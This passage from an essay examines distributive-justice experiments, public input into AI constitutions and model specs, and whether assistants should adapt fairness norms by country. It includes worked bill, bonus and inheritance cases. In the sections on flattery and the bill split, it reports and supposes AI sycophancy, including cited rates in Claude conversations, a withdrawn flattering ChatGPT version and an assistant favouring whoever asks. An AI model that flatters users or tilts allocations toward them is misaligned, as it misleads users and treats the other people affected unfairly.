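| 2 | 13,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 | 22,000 | 28,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 14,000 | 16,000 | 21,000 | 24,000 | 31,000 | 21,200 |
| 4 | 15,000 | 16,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 | 21,000 | 18,200 |

- Maximising the lowest income, as Rawls predicted, selects distribution 4.
- Maximising the average, as Harsanyi predicted, selects distribution 1.
- Maximising the average above a guaranteed minimum, or floor, selects distribution 3 if the floor is 14,000.
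- Maximising the average while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes selects distribution 2 if the limit is 15,000.

Each group then discussed which principle to adopt, for about 25 minutes on average, and could propose other principles. In most of the experiments, the group's choice had to be unanimous in a secret ballot. The researchers then picked a distribution that fitted the chosen principle and randomly assigned each student an income class. If a group could not agree, the researchers picked any distribution at random.

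Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 78% chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum. Ten groups chose to maximise the average with no minimum, and only one chose to maximise the lowest income. In their discussions, students wanted to make sure nobody went hungry, but they worried that a high minimum would discourage work, and few saw a reason to cap high incomes.

The experiments took place in Manitoba, Florida, Maryland and Warsaw, while Poland still had a communist government. *Principles of Distributive Justice* (Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa, 1991) reports the Polish replication, in which nine of the twelve groups that reached agreement chose a floor. Another seven groups failed to agree, probably because the experimenters asked them to vote after five minutes and did not let them resume the discussion. Every North American group that needed unanimity reached it.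 The floor was the most popular choice in all three countries, but fewer than half of the Polish groups adopted it.

### How high should the floor be?

Groups that chose a floor also had to set its level. The average was between about 10,000 and 11,000 dollars a year at the three North American sites, but almost 20,000 in Poland.

The level of a floor can matter as much as the principle, so two groups that both vote for "a floor" can still disagree as much as Rawls and Harsanyi did. In the table above, a floor of 12,000 selects distribution 1, as Harsanyi's principle does, while a floor of 15,000 selects distribution 4, as Rawls's principle does.

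Ana, Ben and Carl could likewise agree to guarantee everyone a certain amount of the bonus and divide the rest by work done.

| Guaranteed amount | Ana | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 540 | 270 | 90 |
| 100 | 460 | 280 | 160 |
| 250 | 340 | 295 | 265 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The guarantee sets *k*, the weight on equity in the formula that mixes equity with equality. People who agree to have some guarantee agree only that *k* is below 1.

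The list also has no principle that pays people in proportion to what they contributed. All four principles concern the pattern of incomes. The philosopher Robert Nozick criticised theories of this kind for ignoring that what people are entitled to depends on how they acquired it. A meritocrat might likewise complain that a choice among these four principles ignores who did the work. Students could have proposed a rule based on work, but a group short of time will probably pick from the list in front of it.

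Different ways of making people impartial can produce different choices. *What experiments can teach us about justice and impartiality*, by Allard and Cova, describes a study by Aguiar and colleagues in which impartial spectators chose more equal divisions than people behind a veil of ignorance did. This makes sense because, unlike spectators, people behind the veil are gambling with their own income and may accept some inequality for the chance of a large payoff. Allard and Cova also report that when other researchers asked people which of the two methods a society should use to choose its principles, neither was clearly more popular. A developer who wants an impartial rule would still have to choose between them.

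### A principle for an AI helper

The philosopher Iason Gabriel suggested in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that we ask what principles people would choose for AI from behind the veil of ignorance. He expected the answer to depend on the AI's role, so a consumer product and a system used in public welfare might need different principles.

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tried this with 2,508 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant harvested trees for money in a group of four whose other members were computer programs. Some fields had many more trees than others. An AI assistant could either help the players with the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the richest. Some participants chose between these principles before learning which field they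 had, and others afterwards.

In four of the five experiments, people behind the veil were more likely to choose help for the worst-off. In the second experiment, the odds were 2.6 times as high, enough to raise a 50% share to 72%. In the fifth, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" but kept the charts showing their effects, and they found no significant difference. The effect may therefore depend partly on words such as "most disadvantaged", so a developer who translates the principles could change the result without meaning to.

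The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. Some people had chosen to help the worst-off but would now gain more from the other principle. In the second experiment, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. But the second choice was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping their first one. Czarnik's *Justice in the Shadow of Self-Interest* (2006) reports that in a laboratory in Kraków, the vast majority of participants abandoned the norm they had judged fair behind the veil when their own money was at stake.

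Weidinger and colleagues argue that the veil works by making people think about fairness. In the first experiment, mentioning fairness when explaining a choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. I would not put much weight on this comparison, because participants explained their choices after making them, and someone who has just chosen to help the worst-off will naturally call that fair.

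The experiment also offered only two principles, so it can't show whether people would have preferred the floor that was popular with the students. The paper suggests testing such mixed principles, as well as equal help for everyone, and repeating the study in other cultures.

Making people less selfish won't necessarily bring their choices closer together. Kurschilgen (2023), in *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, explains why. Two selfish people with different ideals may both keep most of the money. If each reflects on what is right, one may move toward equality and the other toward the largest total, so their choices end up further apart. In the model from the first section, reflection raises β, the weight on fairness, but people can still differ in *m*, the share they think is fair.

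### Rules and statements designed by AI

An AI can also search for a rule that people will accept. In 2022, Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind had groups of four play a game in which each player received some coins and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew, and a rule determined how much each player got back. The researchers trained simulated players to contribute and vote as real players did, then trained an AI to find a rule that the simulated players would vote for. When real people played under both the AI's rule and a standard alternative, most voted for the AI's rule.

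The rule paid people largely according to the share of their starting coins they contributed, so putting in 2 coins out of 4 counted for about as much as putting in 5 out of 10. It paid very little to players who kept most of their coins. This is close to the meritocratic view, because players had done nothing to earn their starting coins. But when the starting amounts were unequal, each group had one richer player and three poorer ones. A rule that gave no advantage for starting with more coins was therefore likely to win a majority, and voters knew whether they had been the richer player or one of the poorer ones.

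In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues used AI to look for agreement on political questions. Members of small groups in the United Kingdom wrote down their opinions, and a language model drafted statements that the whole group might endorse. A second model predicted how each member would rank the statements. The members criticised the winning draft, and the AI revised it. Members preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together.

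Agreeing on a statement is easier than agreeing on a division. Ana, Ben and Carl could all accept "Pay should reflect both effort and hardship" and still ask for 540, 300 and 500. To test whether the statement had resolved any of their disagreement, a researcher would need to ask each of them for amounts afterwards.

Both experiments are now dated. The 2024 one used a language model from 2022 that was far weaker than current assistants. Developers have since used AI to turn public opinion into proposed rules for their own models, a similar task with more practical consequences.

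### Public input into an assistant's principles

Some developers train assistants to follow a written list of principles, often called a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let the public help write one. They recruited 1,002 American adults who had some familiarity with generative AI, and balanced the sample by age, gender, income and region. The participants proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. After the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, 275 remained.

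A program sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers then multiplied the share of each group that agreed with a statement:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution. Suppose group A is twice as large as group B, and 95% of A but only 20% of B support a statement. The statement has 70% support overall, but its score is 0.19.

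No statement could pass without the support of at least 72.3% of each group, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. But the rule protects only the groups that the program finds. If a minority it doesn't find makes up 10% of both A and B, and only its members object to a statement, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes.

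This method also leaves out whatever people disagree about most. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other supported a statement that the AI should divide bonuses by work done, the statement would score 0.48 and fail. A statement in favour of equal bonuses would probably do worse. The constitution would then contain no rule for bonuses, and the assistant would rely on whatever it had learned elsewhere.

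Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The first showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions and did about as well in mathematics, language, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, the first model tended to reframe the issue positively where the other refused to answer. None of these tests measured how the models divide money. The researchers also had no direct measure of how closely a model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet studied whether such models follow a specific principle.

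OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) covers more countries. About a third of its roughly 1,000 participants lived in the United States and the rest in 18 other countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. All had to be able to read English. The participants ranked answers, and OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers by applying the company's Model Spec. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

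The 80% figure may overstate how well the document matches public opinion, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. Researchers and a reasoning model then drafted changes to the Model Spec, and the changes went through internal review. OpenAI reports the changes but no test of how they affected a model's behaviour. It did not take its final proposals back to the participants.

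The company focused on preferences that its participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. This is a sensible place to start when revising a document for everyone. For allocation norms, though, it has the same drawback as the American constitution, because an assistant needs guidance on the disagreements.

### Does having a say matter equally everywhere?

These projects assume that people will find principles more legitimate if the public had a say in them. Psychologists call this say "voice", and many studies have found that people react better to decisions when they have it. Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues (2001), in *Culture and Procedural Justice*, tested whether this effect depends on power distance, which is how far people accept unequal power. In their first two experiments, students imagined working at a company going through major changes. Some read that the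 company consulted staff before making decisions, and others read that it did not. The researchers then measured how committed the students would feel to the company.

| Students | Scale | Not consulted | Consulted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, first experiment | 1 to 5 | 2.63 | 3.57 | 0.94 |
| China | 1 to 5 | 3.27 | 3.60 | 0.33 |
| United States, second experiment | 1 to 7 | 3.05 | 4.56 | 1.51 |
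| Mexico | 1 to 7 | 3.80 | 4.81 | 1.01 |

Students in China and Mexico, which have higher power distance, minded less when the company did not consult them, but they still preferred to be consulted. In a third study, people recalled a recent dispute, and their satisfaction with how it ended correlated more strongly with voice in Germany (r = 0.70) than in Hong Kong (r = 0.50).

Part of the difference in the first experiment may come from how students understood the story. When asked whether the manager who never consulted anyone tried to involve people in decisions, American students gave an average rating of 1.60 out of 5 and Chinese students gave 2.90. The effects were also small. In the first three studies, the interaction between voice and culture explained another 1 to 3% of the variation in people's reactions.

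Commitment and satisfaction also differ from fairness. Brockner and colleagues cite earlier research by Lind, Tyler and Huo, who found that voice was as strongly related to perceived fairness in cultures with high power distance as in those with low. People everywhere may think it fairer to be consulted, but in some places they may be less upset when they aren't.

The fourth study shows why developers should not apply this difference to whole countries. Among 253 employees of one company in Guangzhou, those who were less accepting of hierarchy were more committed, more satisfied and less inclined to leave when they had more say, but having a say made almost no difference to those who were more accepting of it. A public vote on an assistant's principles might therefore reassure some Chinese users and matter little to others. People who think experts or officials should make such decisions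 may not see a vote as neutral.

### From a small group to a population

Suppose 78% of five-person groups unanimously choose a floor. Support for a floor in the population they come from could still vary widely. If groups agreed only when all five members had wanted a floor from the start, about 95% of the population would have to want one, because 0.95⁵ is about 0.78. If every group instead adopted whatever most of its members had wanted, and the others went along, 66% support would be enough.

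Unanimity therefore doesn't show how many people held a view before the discussion, and some who voted for the floor may have done so just to finish. Lissowski and colleagues found that students ranking the principles individually put the floor highest and Rawls's principle lowest, so the groups probably did not create the preference. But the participants were university students, and only twelve Polish groups took part, nine of which chose a floor. Even if those groups were a random sample of all possible Polish groups, the true share choosing a floor could be from about 43% to 95%.

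Groups are still useful for finding rules that nobody would have put in a survey. A developer could ask small groups in several countries to propose a rule for dividing bonuses, including the size of any guarantee. It could then ask random samples in each country whether they would accept each proposal and how they would divide a particular bonus of 900 under it. If most Norwegians and most Indians accepted a guarantee, but the Norwegians set it at 50 and the Indians at 250, they would agree on a principle and the developer would still have no single division to recommend.

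## Should an assistant adapt its fairness norm to the user?

Out of respect for local norms, a developer with these results could have the assistant suggest a guarantee of 50 to Norwegians and 250 to Indians. This assumes that a norm is right for a society because most of its members hold it, which no survey can show.

### What disagreement proves

Written out, the argument for adapting goes like this:

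1. Different societies accept different allocation norms.
2. No standard outside a society's own norms can show that one norm is better than another.
3. So each norm is right for the society that accepts it.
4. So an assistant should apply the norm of the user's society.

Survey evidence bears only on the first line, and it is much stronger for some differences than for others.

The second line doesn't follow from the first. Astronomers once disagreed about whether the Earth moves, but their disagreement had no bearing on whether it did. A relativist, who thinks moral claims are true only relative to a society, can reply that observation settled that question and that nothing similar could settle whether Ana deserves 540. That may be right, but it is an argument about the nature of ethics, and its strength doesn't depend on whether countries divide money differently.

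Even if the second line is true, the third doesn't follow, because perhaps none of the norms is right anywhere. The fourth line tells everyone to respect each society's norms, which is the kind of universal rule that the second line excludes. The philosopher Bernard Williams made this objection to relativism in *Morality* (1972). Relativism doesn't give people a reason to be tolerant, though they can have excellent reasons of other kinds.

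One principle can also produce different divisions in different places. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl agree that Carl should first get whatever part of his 300 medical bill he has to pay himself, and that they should divide the rest of the 900 by work done. In a country where public insurance pays 250 of the bill, Ana gets 510, Ben 255 and Carl 135. In a country where Carl has to pay the whole bill, they get 360, 180 and 360. A researcher who saw only the shares might report that the two countries have different norms. To get the division right, an assistant needs to know what Carl's insurance covers, and his nationality is only a rough clue to that.

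People in the same society can disagree about what is fair. In the experiment on children's earnings, 19% of the adults in Shanghai equalised completely, so any other norm attributed to the city is at best the norm of the rest. People who do badly under a custom may reject it, and they often had little say in making it. A daughter who inherits half as much as her brother may think this is right, or she may object and have nobody to tell. If an assistant treats the custom as her society's view, it takes her brother's side without knowing anything about the dispute.

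These objections don't show that one norm is right for everyone. When careful people with the same facts reach different conclusions, either side could be mistaken, so disagreement is still a reason for modesty. This applies equally to a company in San Francisco choosing a default for the whole world.

### Rawls, Walzer and Gabriel

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that people who live under free institutions and reason well will still disagree about religion, philosophy and how to live, a condition he called reasonable pluralism. They disagree because the evidence is complex, they weigh the same considerations differently, and their judgments depend partly on the lives they have led. This explanation doesn't depend on relativism. Rawls looked for political principles that people with different views could each accept for their own reasons.

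Much of the disagreement about the 900 fits this description. Ana and Ben can both be reasonable if one gives more weight to work and the other to the group's future. But for Rawls, a reasonable person offers others fair terms and regards them as free and equal. The view that some people's claims count for less because of their sex is therefore unreasonable, however many people hold it. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, which people can't easily leave, so his theory doesn't cover how three colleagues should share a bonus.

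The American philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that different goods should be distributed by different norms. Medical care should go to people who need it, and offices to people who are qualified. Money may buy many other things, but not votes or court verdicts. The evidence partly supports this as a description of how people think. The Indian students in Krishnan's study switched between merit and need depending largely on what they were dividing. This suggests that an assistant may do better to choose a norm based on the kind of good than on the user's country.

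Walzer also thought that the fair way to distribute a good depends on what the members of a society understand that good to be, which brings him closer to relativism. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that members often have no shared understanding. Americans, for example, have argued for decades over whether medical care should be bought or provided according to need. Walzer answered that a society divided in this way should leave room for people to express their disagreement. An assistant that announced "the American view" of medical care would leave no room for it.

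Gabriel's 2020 paper applied this line of thought to AI. He argued that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than to work out which moral theory is true. One candidate he discussed was human rights, which people from many traditions support for different reasons. A commitment to equal rights would rule out some divisions, such as lower pay for women who do the same work, but it would leave open whether Ana should get 540 or 300.

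### Four policies

For the cases that remain open, a developer has roughly four options. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three aims that overlap with them. Overton pluralism, named after the "Overton window" of views that the public finds acceptable, means that a model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. Steerable pluralism means that it faithfully takes on a particular perspective. Distributional pluralism means that its answers vary in the same proportions as those of some population.

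| Policy | Reply to "How should we split the 900?" | Kind of pluralism |
|---|---|---|
| One norm for all | The same division for everyone, say 540, 270 and 90 | None |
| Adapt by country | The division most people in the user's country prefer, or one drawn at random in proportion to their views | Steerable, or distributional if drawn at random |
| Adapt to what the user says | 540, 270 and 90 if the user wants pay to follow work | Steerable |
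| Set out the options | 540, 270 and 90, or 300 each, or 200, 200 and 500, with what each would mean | Overton |

The main advantage of using one norm for everyone is that people know what to expect. Ana and Carl get the same answer if they describe the same facts, neither can improve it by claiming to be from somewhere else, and outsiders can check the rule and criticise it. People can also learn to discount a known bias. But the developer has to choose the norm, which then reaches hundreds of millions of people. In 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered users, it conceded that "a single default can't capture every preference". Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) raises the related concern that, because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them all toward its own views could make society's views more uniform.

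Adapting by country meets expectations better. If everyone at a table in Seoul expects the eldest to pay, someone who suggests four equal shares may embarrass the group. People also plan around customs, and those who have kept their side of one can fairly complain if the others suddenly drop it. Adapting by country also requires no effort from the user, because the assistant doesn't have to ask a question.

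Adapting to the fairness rule a user states leaves the choice to the user, and the statement is better evidence of their view than their nationality. If Ana, Ben and Carl have agreed to divide pay according to work, they want the assistant to calculate their shares, not discuss fairness. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* counts both cultural alignment and personalisation as steerable pluralism, but a developer who infers a rule from a user's country is making the choice for them.

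Setting out the options shows people that they have a choice. Ana may never have considered that the group could pay Carl's bill first, and seeing that this would cost her 340 helps her decide whether she is willing. A list of options also suits groups, since everyone can find their own view on it. Developers can probably build this with fairly modest resources. An earlier system needed several community-specific models and another model to merge their answers, but *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to give such answers directly.

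If an assistant lists all the reasonable options, someone still has to decide which ones are reasonable. People in some places would call a division that gives women less for the same work reasonable, and people in others would not. A developer who draws up the list has therefore either made a moral judgment or adapted by country without saying so. Lists are also tiresome for someone who just wants to pay for dinner and leave.

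### Why nationality is a poor guess

An assistant that assumes users hold their country's most common view of fairness will often be wrong about more than half of them. In the experiment by Almås and colleagues, meritocrats were the largest group in both the United States (37.5%) and Norway (42.5%). Such an assistant would therefore treat Americans and Norwegians identically, despite their disagreement about luck, and would be wrong about 62.5% of the Americans and 57.5% of the Norwegians.

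If the assistant picked its answer at random, choosing each view as often as Americans hold it, it would match an American user's view at most 28% of the time (0.153² + 0.375² + 0.294² + 0.178²). The figure for Norwegians is 33%. Distributional pluralism is useful for predicting survey results or telling someone how opinion divides, but it is a poor way to advise one person, who wants an answer that fits their own case.

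Asking is usually much better. Let p be the share of people who hold the commonest view, and e the chance that a user misunderstands the question. If using the wrong norm costs the user L, and answering a question costs c, the assistant should ask when

(1 − p − e) × L > c

Suppose p is 50%, e is 5% and a question takes 10 seconds. If a bad draft of a bonus plan wastes 10 minutes, asking saves 4.5 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. If a wrong split of a restaurant bill takes only 20 seconds to correct, asking saves 9 seconds on average, slightly less than the question takes. These numbers are invented, but they show why one policy needn't suit both requests. The formula counts only the user's time. A wrong bonus also costs the employees money, which strengthens the case for asking.

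Nationality has other problems as a signal. An assistant may have to infer it from language or location, which could point to either India or Norway for an Indian engineer in Oslo. The people sharing the money may also come from different countries. Models tend to portray people from the same country as more alike than they are, so an Egyptian who asks about a will might get an answer based on a stereotype that most Egyptians may not fit.

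An assistant can still use country information without assuming what the user thinks is fair. The information can help it identify which laws apply, who pays medical bills, and what the other people involved may expect. It can also help the assistant suggest an option that the user would otherwise miss.

### Flattery and memory

An assistant that adapts to what people say can easily end up telling them what they want to hear, as Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot tended to do. Anthropic's 2026 study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The relationship figure is relevant because partners, siblings and friends often argue about money and housework, and the assistant usually hears from only one of them.

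A user may state a fairness rule or only the result they want. A user who says "We agreed to pay by hours worked" has to accept whatever figure that rule produces. If the user says only "I think I should get more than Ben", an assistant that tries to please the user can always find a norm that supports the claim. It might recommend equity if the user worked longest, need if the user has debts, and equality if neither is true.

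A developer can test whether an assistant's recommendation depends on who is asking by giving it the same facts several times, as if from each person involved. For example, it might recommend 540 for Ana when she asks but 300 for her when Carl asks. The facts should be identical in every version, because a different recommendation could be legitimate if Carl mentioned a bill that Ana left out. One version should also come from a stranger with no stake in the outcome.

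Memory makes the problem harder. An assistant that remembers from an earlier chat that a user split the rent equally with a housemate last year might conclude that the user generally favors equal shares, and suggest equal bonuses for the user's staff. But people apply different norms to housemates and employees, and the user may have changed their mind since then. Remembered facts, such as the number of people in a household, are safer to reuse than remembered norms.

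There is little direct evidence so far on this kind of personalisation. Wedgwood and colleagues did not study long-term memory or ask their models to divide anything, and Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot knew the user's leaning from the conversation itself. An assistant with years of chats could be worse, because it would have more material for flattery, or better, because it would understand the user's situation.

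### Advice, allocation and other people's shares

A person can reject an assistant's advice or ask someone else, but when the assistant allocates resources, its output is the decision, or close to it. For example, a charity may use an assistant to rank applicants and then pay the first fifty without looking further.

Adapting to the user is much harder to defend when the assistant helps allocate aid. Suppose 60% of the charity's caseworkers think need means low income and 40% think it means large debts, and the assistant follows whichever view a caseworker expresses. Two applicants in identical circumstances, each with a randomly assigned caseworker, would then face different rules 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) without knowing it. The charity should choose a rule, publish it, apply it to everyone and let applicants appeal. Its rule may differ from that of a charity in another country, as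 long as its own applicants can count on it.

An assistant that only advises still has to distinguish what the user wants from what is fair to others. If Ana asks for help negotiating a larger share, the assistant can help her make the best honest case for 540. If she asks what would be fair, Carl's bill is relevant even though it doesn't help her. If all three ask together, the assistant has no reason to favour whoever is typing.

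### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) announces a revision organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask it to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't infer such a request from what it thinks they want to hear.

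This amounts to steerable pluralism on the condition that the user does the steering. It would seem to rule out silently choosing a fairness norm based on the user's country. But under the revised Spec, the model should also follow relevant social norms and attend to the circumstances of the people affected, and these two instructions can conflict. If a custom gives one person much less, following it may mean neglecting that person's circumstances. "Relevant" also leaves open whose norms the model should follow when a family or company spans two countries.

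In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage that warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may raise consequences that the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but it shouldn't treat a decision it predicts as one they have already made. Guessing a user's fairness norm is wrong for the same reason, even when the guess is likely to be correct. Mowshowitz also reports several new pages on how to use context and past conversations without overgeneralising from them.

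In an earlier version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised more transparency when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour, for instance because of local laws. A similar promise about fairness norms would be useful, because users in Norway and India ought to be able to find out if an assistant suggests different guarantees in the two countries.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should follow instructions from a group that includes users and the businesses that build products with it. It should take into account the interests of everyone else an answer affects, but not follow their instructions. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing its interests. When a user's wishes conflict with other people's wellbeing, the constitution compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes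 that protect others".

The comparison works best where a code exists. A contractor can look up how wide a fire exit must be, but no code settles whether Carl should get 90 or 500. For such cases, the constitution lists values for Claude to weigh, in no particular order, including people's autonomy, the protection of vulnerable groups, and equal and fair treatment. It doesn't specify how much each should count.

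The constitution makes balanced perspectives on controversial topics the default, but businesses can switch this off for uses such as debate practice. It also describes deliberately vague answers as a form of cowardice. Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but not more often than a simple task requires. Anthropic writes that users and businesses "don't change the norms we use to evaluate" Claude's behaviour, but they supply context that changes which action is best. This is close to the point about Carl's insurance.

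These documents describe how the companies want their assistants to behave, which may differ from how the assistants actually behave. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude.

### Friends splitting a bill

Four friends have a restaurant bill of 160. Their orders came to 70, 40, 30 and 20, and the one who ordered least is a student. One of them photographs the receipt and asks an assistant what each person owes.

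If the friends split the bill evenly, each pays 40. If they each pay for what they ordered, the student pays 20 less and the person who ordered the most pays 30 more. The friends might also let the student off and pay about 53 each. In some groups, one person would pay for everything, with the understanding that someone else will pay next time.

One default for everyone is fine here, as long as the assistant states it. It could reply that an even split is 40 each and that it can also divide the bill by what each person ordered. This takes one line, and the friends can change the answer before anyone pays. Listing every option and the philosophy behind it would be the over-careful kind of answer that Anthropic's constitution warns against. If the user has said that the group always pays by order, the assistant should split the bill that way.

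Country matters very little, even though customs for sharing bills vary. The friends know their own habits better than the assistant does, so the most it could usefully add is the option of taking turns. It matters more that the assistant gives the same answer whichever friend asks. An assistant that favored the user would suggest 40 each if the person who ordered 70 asked, but suggest that everyone pay for their own order if the student asked.

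### A manager with staff in two countries

A manager has 12,000 for bonuses in two offices that did equal amounts of work. In the Oslo office, Kari did 80% of the work and Olav 20%. In the Shanghai office, Mei did 80% and Jun 20%. The manager asks an assistant to divide the money fairly.

Suppose the assistant gives each office 6,000 for bonuses and adapts the division to the country. In Shanghai it divides the money strictly by work. In Oslo it divides half by work and half equally, so *k*, the weight on equity, is one half.

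| | Share of the office's work | Adapted by country | Equity in both offices | *k* of one half in both offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kari, Oslo | 80% | 3,900 | 4,800 | 3,900 |
| Olav, Oslo | 20% | 2,100 | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Mei, Shanghai | 80% | 4,800 | 4,800 | 3,900 |
| Jun, Shanghai | 20% | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,100 |

Kari gets 900 less than Mei for the same share of the work, and Jun gets 900 less than Olav. Neither Kari nor Jun agreed to this, and they may not share the views the assistant attributes to their countries, since Jun might well prefer the rule in Oslo.

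The evidence is also unclear about which way to adapt. The sixty-country study of strangers would suggest larger gaps in Shanghai, while the older experiments on rewards within a group could suggest smaller ones. An assistant could cite research for either version, and the manager couldn't tell that it had chosen between them.

A company can have good reasons to use different bonus rules in its two offices. Employees mostly compare themselves with people in their own office, and they may have taken their jobs expecting a certain kind of bonus. Prices differ too, so the company might want bonuses to buy the same amount in both places, which would mean applying one principle but paying different sums. Employment law or a collective agreement may also limit what the manager can do. The company should weigh these reasons and tell its staff what it has decided, perhaps after asking both offices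 what they would accept.

The assistant should first ask whether the company already has a bonus rule. If it does, the assistant should apply that rule, not just produce figures that look right. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of AI models in organisations, found that in one domain, models reached similar accuracy in their final answers even though they differed widely in how well they followed an organisation's decision process. A bonus assistant that ranks staff by revenue might match a policy of rewarding effort for several quarters, then fail when Mei's best client goes bankrupt and her revenue falls.

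If the company has no rule, the assistant can show the manager the last two columns of the table and explain who gains from each. It should also mention that using a different rule for each office would pay people differently for the same share of the work, and then the manager can decide. OpenAI's instruction to attend to those affected supports explaining these effects, and Anthropic's respect for decisions within a user's purview supports leaving the choice to the manager. If the assistant pays the bonuses automatically, however, it shouldn't start until the company has set a rule.

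### A family that wants to leave daughters less

A widower with two sons and a daughter has 600,000 to leave. He asks for a draft will that gives each son twice as much as the daughter, as is customary in his family. The sons would get 240,000 each and the daughter 120,000, which is 80,000 less than an equal share.

The law comes first, and here the country really matters.

- French law reserves three quarters of an estate for the children, in equal parts, when there are three or more. The daughter is entitled to at least 150,000, so she could claim another 30,000.
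- In England the father can generally leave his property as he likes, although a child can ask a court for more if the will fails to make reasonable provision.
- Classical Islamic law gives a son twice a daughter's share, and many Muslim-majority countries apply a version of this rule. A father there who wanted to treat his children equally might have to make gifts during his lifetime.

Which law applies can depend on where the father lives, his nationality and where the property is. The assistant needs to ask about these and should recommend a local lawyer. The law doesn't settle what is fair. The same will could be partly void in one country and valid in another, but the daughter would have the same moral complaint in both.

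The father's reasons also matter. He may have given his daughter 80,000 when she married and his sons nothing. Equal treatment over their whole lives would then mean about 226,700 in total for each child, so the will should leave her about 146,700. An unequal will can therefore follow the equality norm, though this one would still leave her too little. Or the sons may have promised to support him and their sister in hard times. He could then ask whether they will keep that promise, and whether she would rather have the money. If his only reason is that daughters should have less, none of the three norms supports him.

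Adapting by country does the most harm in this example. If the assistant wrote the will only because such wills are common where the father comes from, it would be treating the daughter as if she had accepted the custom. The case for a single norm is also stronger here than in the other two examples, because the equal standing of sons and daughters is the sort of principle that Gabriel and Rawls would not leave to local opinion. But the money is the father's, and people may leave money unequally for many reasons. An assistant that refused to draft any unequal will would also turn away a father who wants to leave more to a disabled child.

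OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents don't fully settle the case. The relevant social norms could be those of the father's village or the city where his daughter lives. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to respect his right to decide about his own affairs, to consider the effect on her, and not to lecture people who haven't asked for moral advice. The closest equivalent to the contractor's safety code is the law, which protects her much more in France than in England.

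A sensible answer would explain the relevant law, show what each child would get under an equal division and under the father's plan, and ask whether earlier gifts or promises explain the difference. It could add, in one sentence, that the daughter may see the will as a judgment on her worth and that he might want to talk to her first. If he still wants the unequal will and the law allows it, the assistant can draft it and, if he asks for its opinion, say openly that it disagrees.

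The assistant should not help the father hide assets from his daughter or get around her legal share. If one of the sons is asking on his father's behalf, the assistant has more reason to be careful, because the son stands to gain 40,000. If the son wants a document in which his sister gives up her inheritance, the assistant should insist that she first learn what she is entitled to and get advice from someone her brothers haven't chosen.
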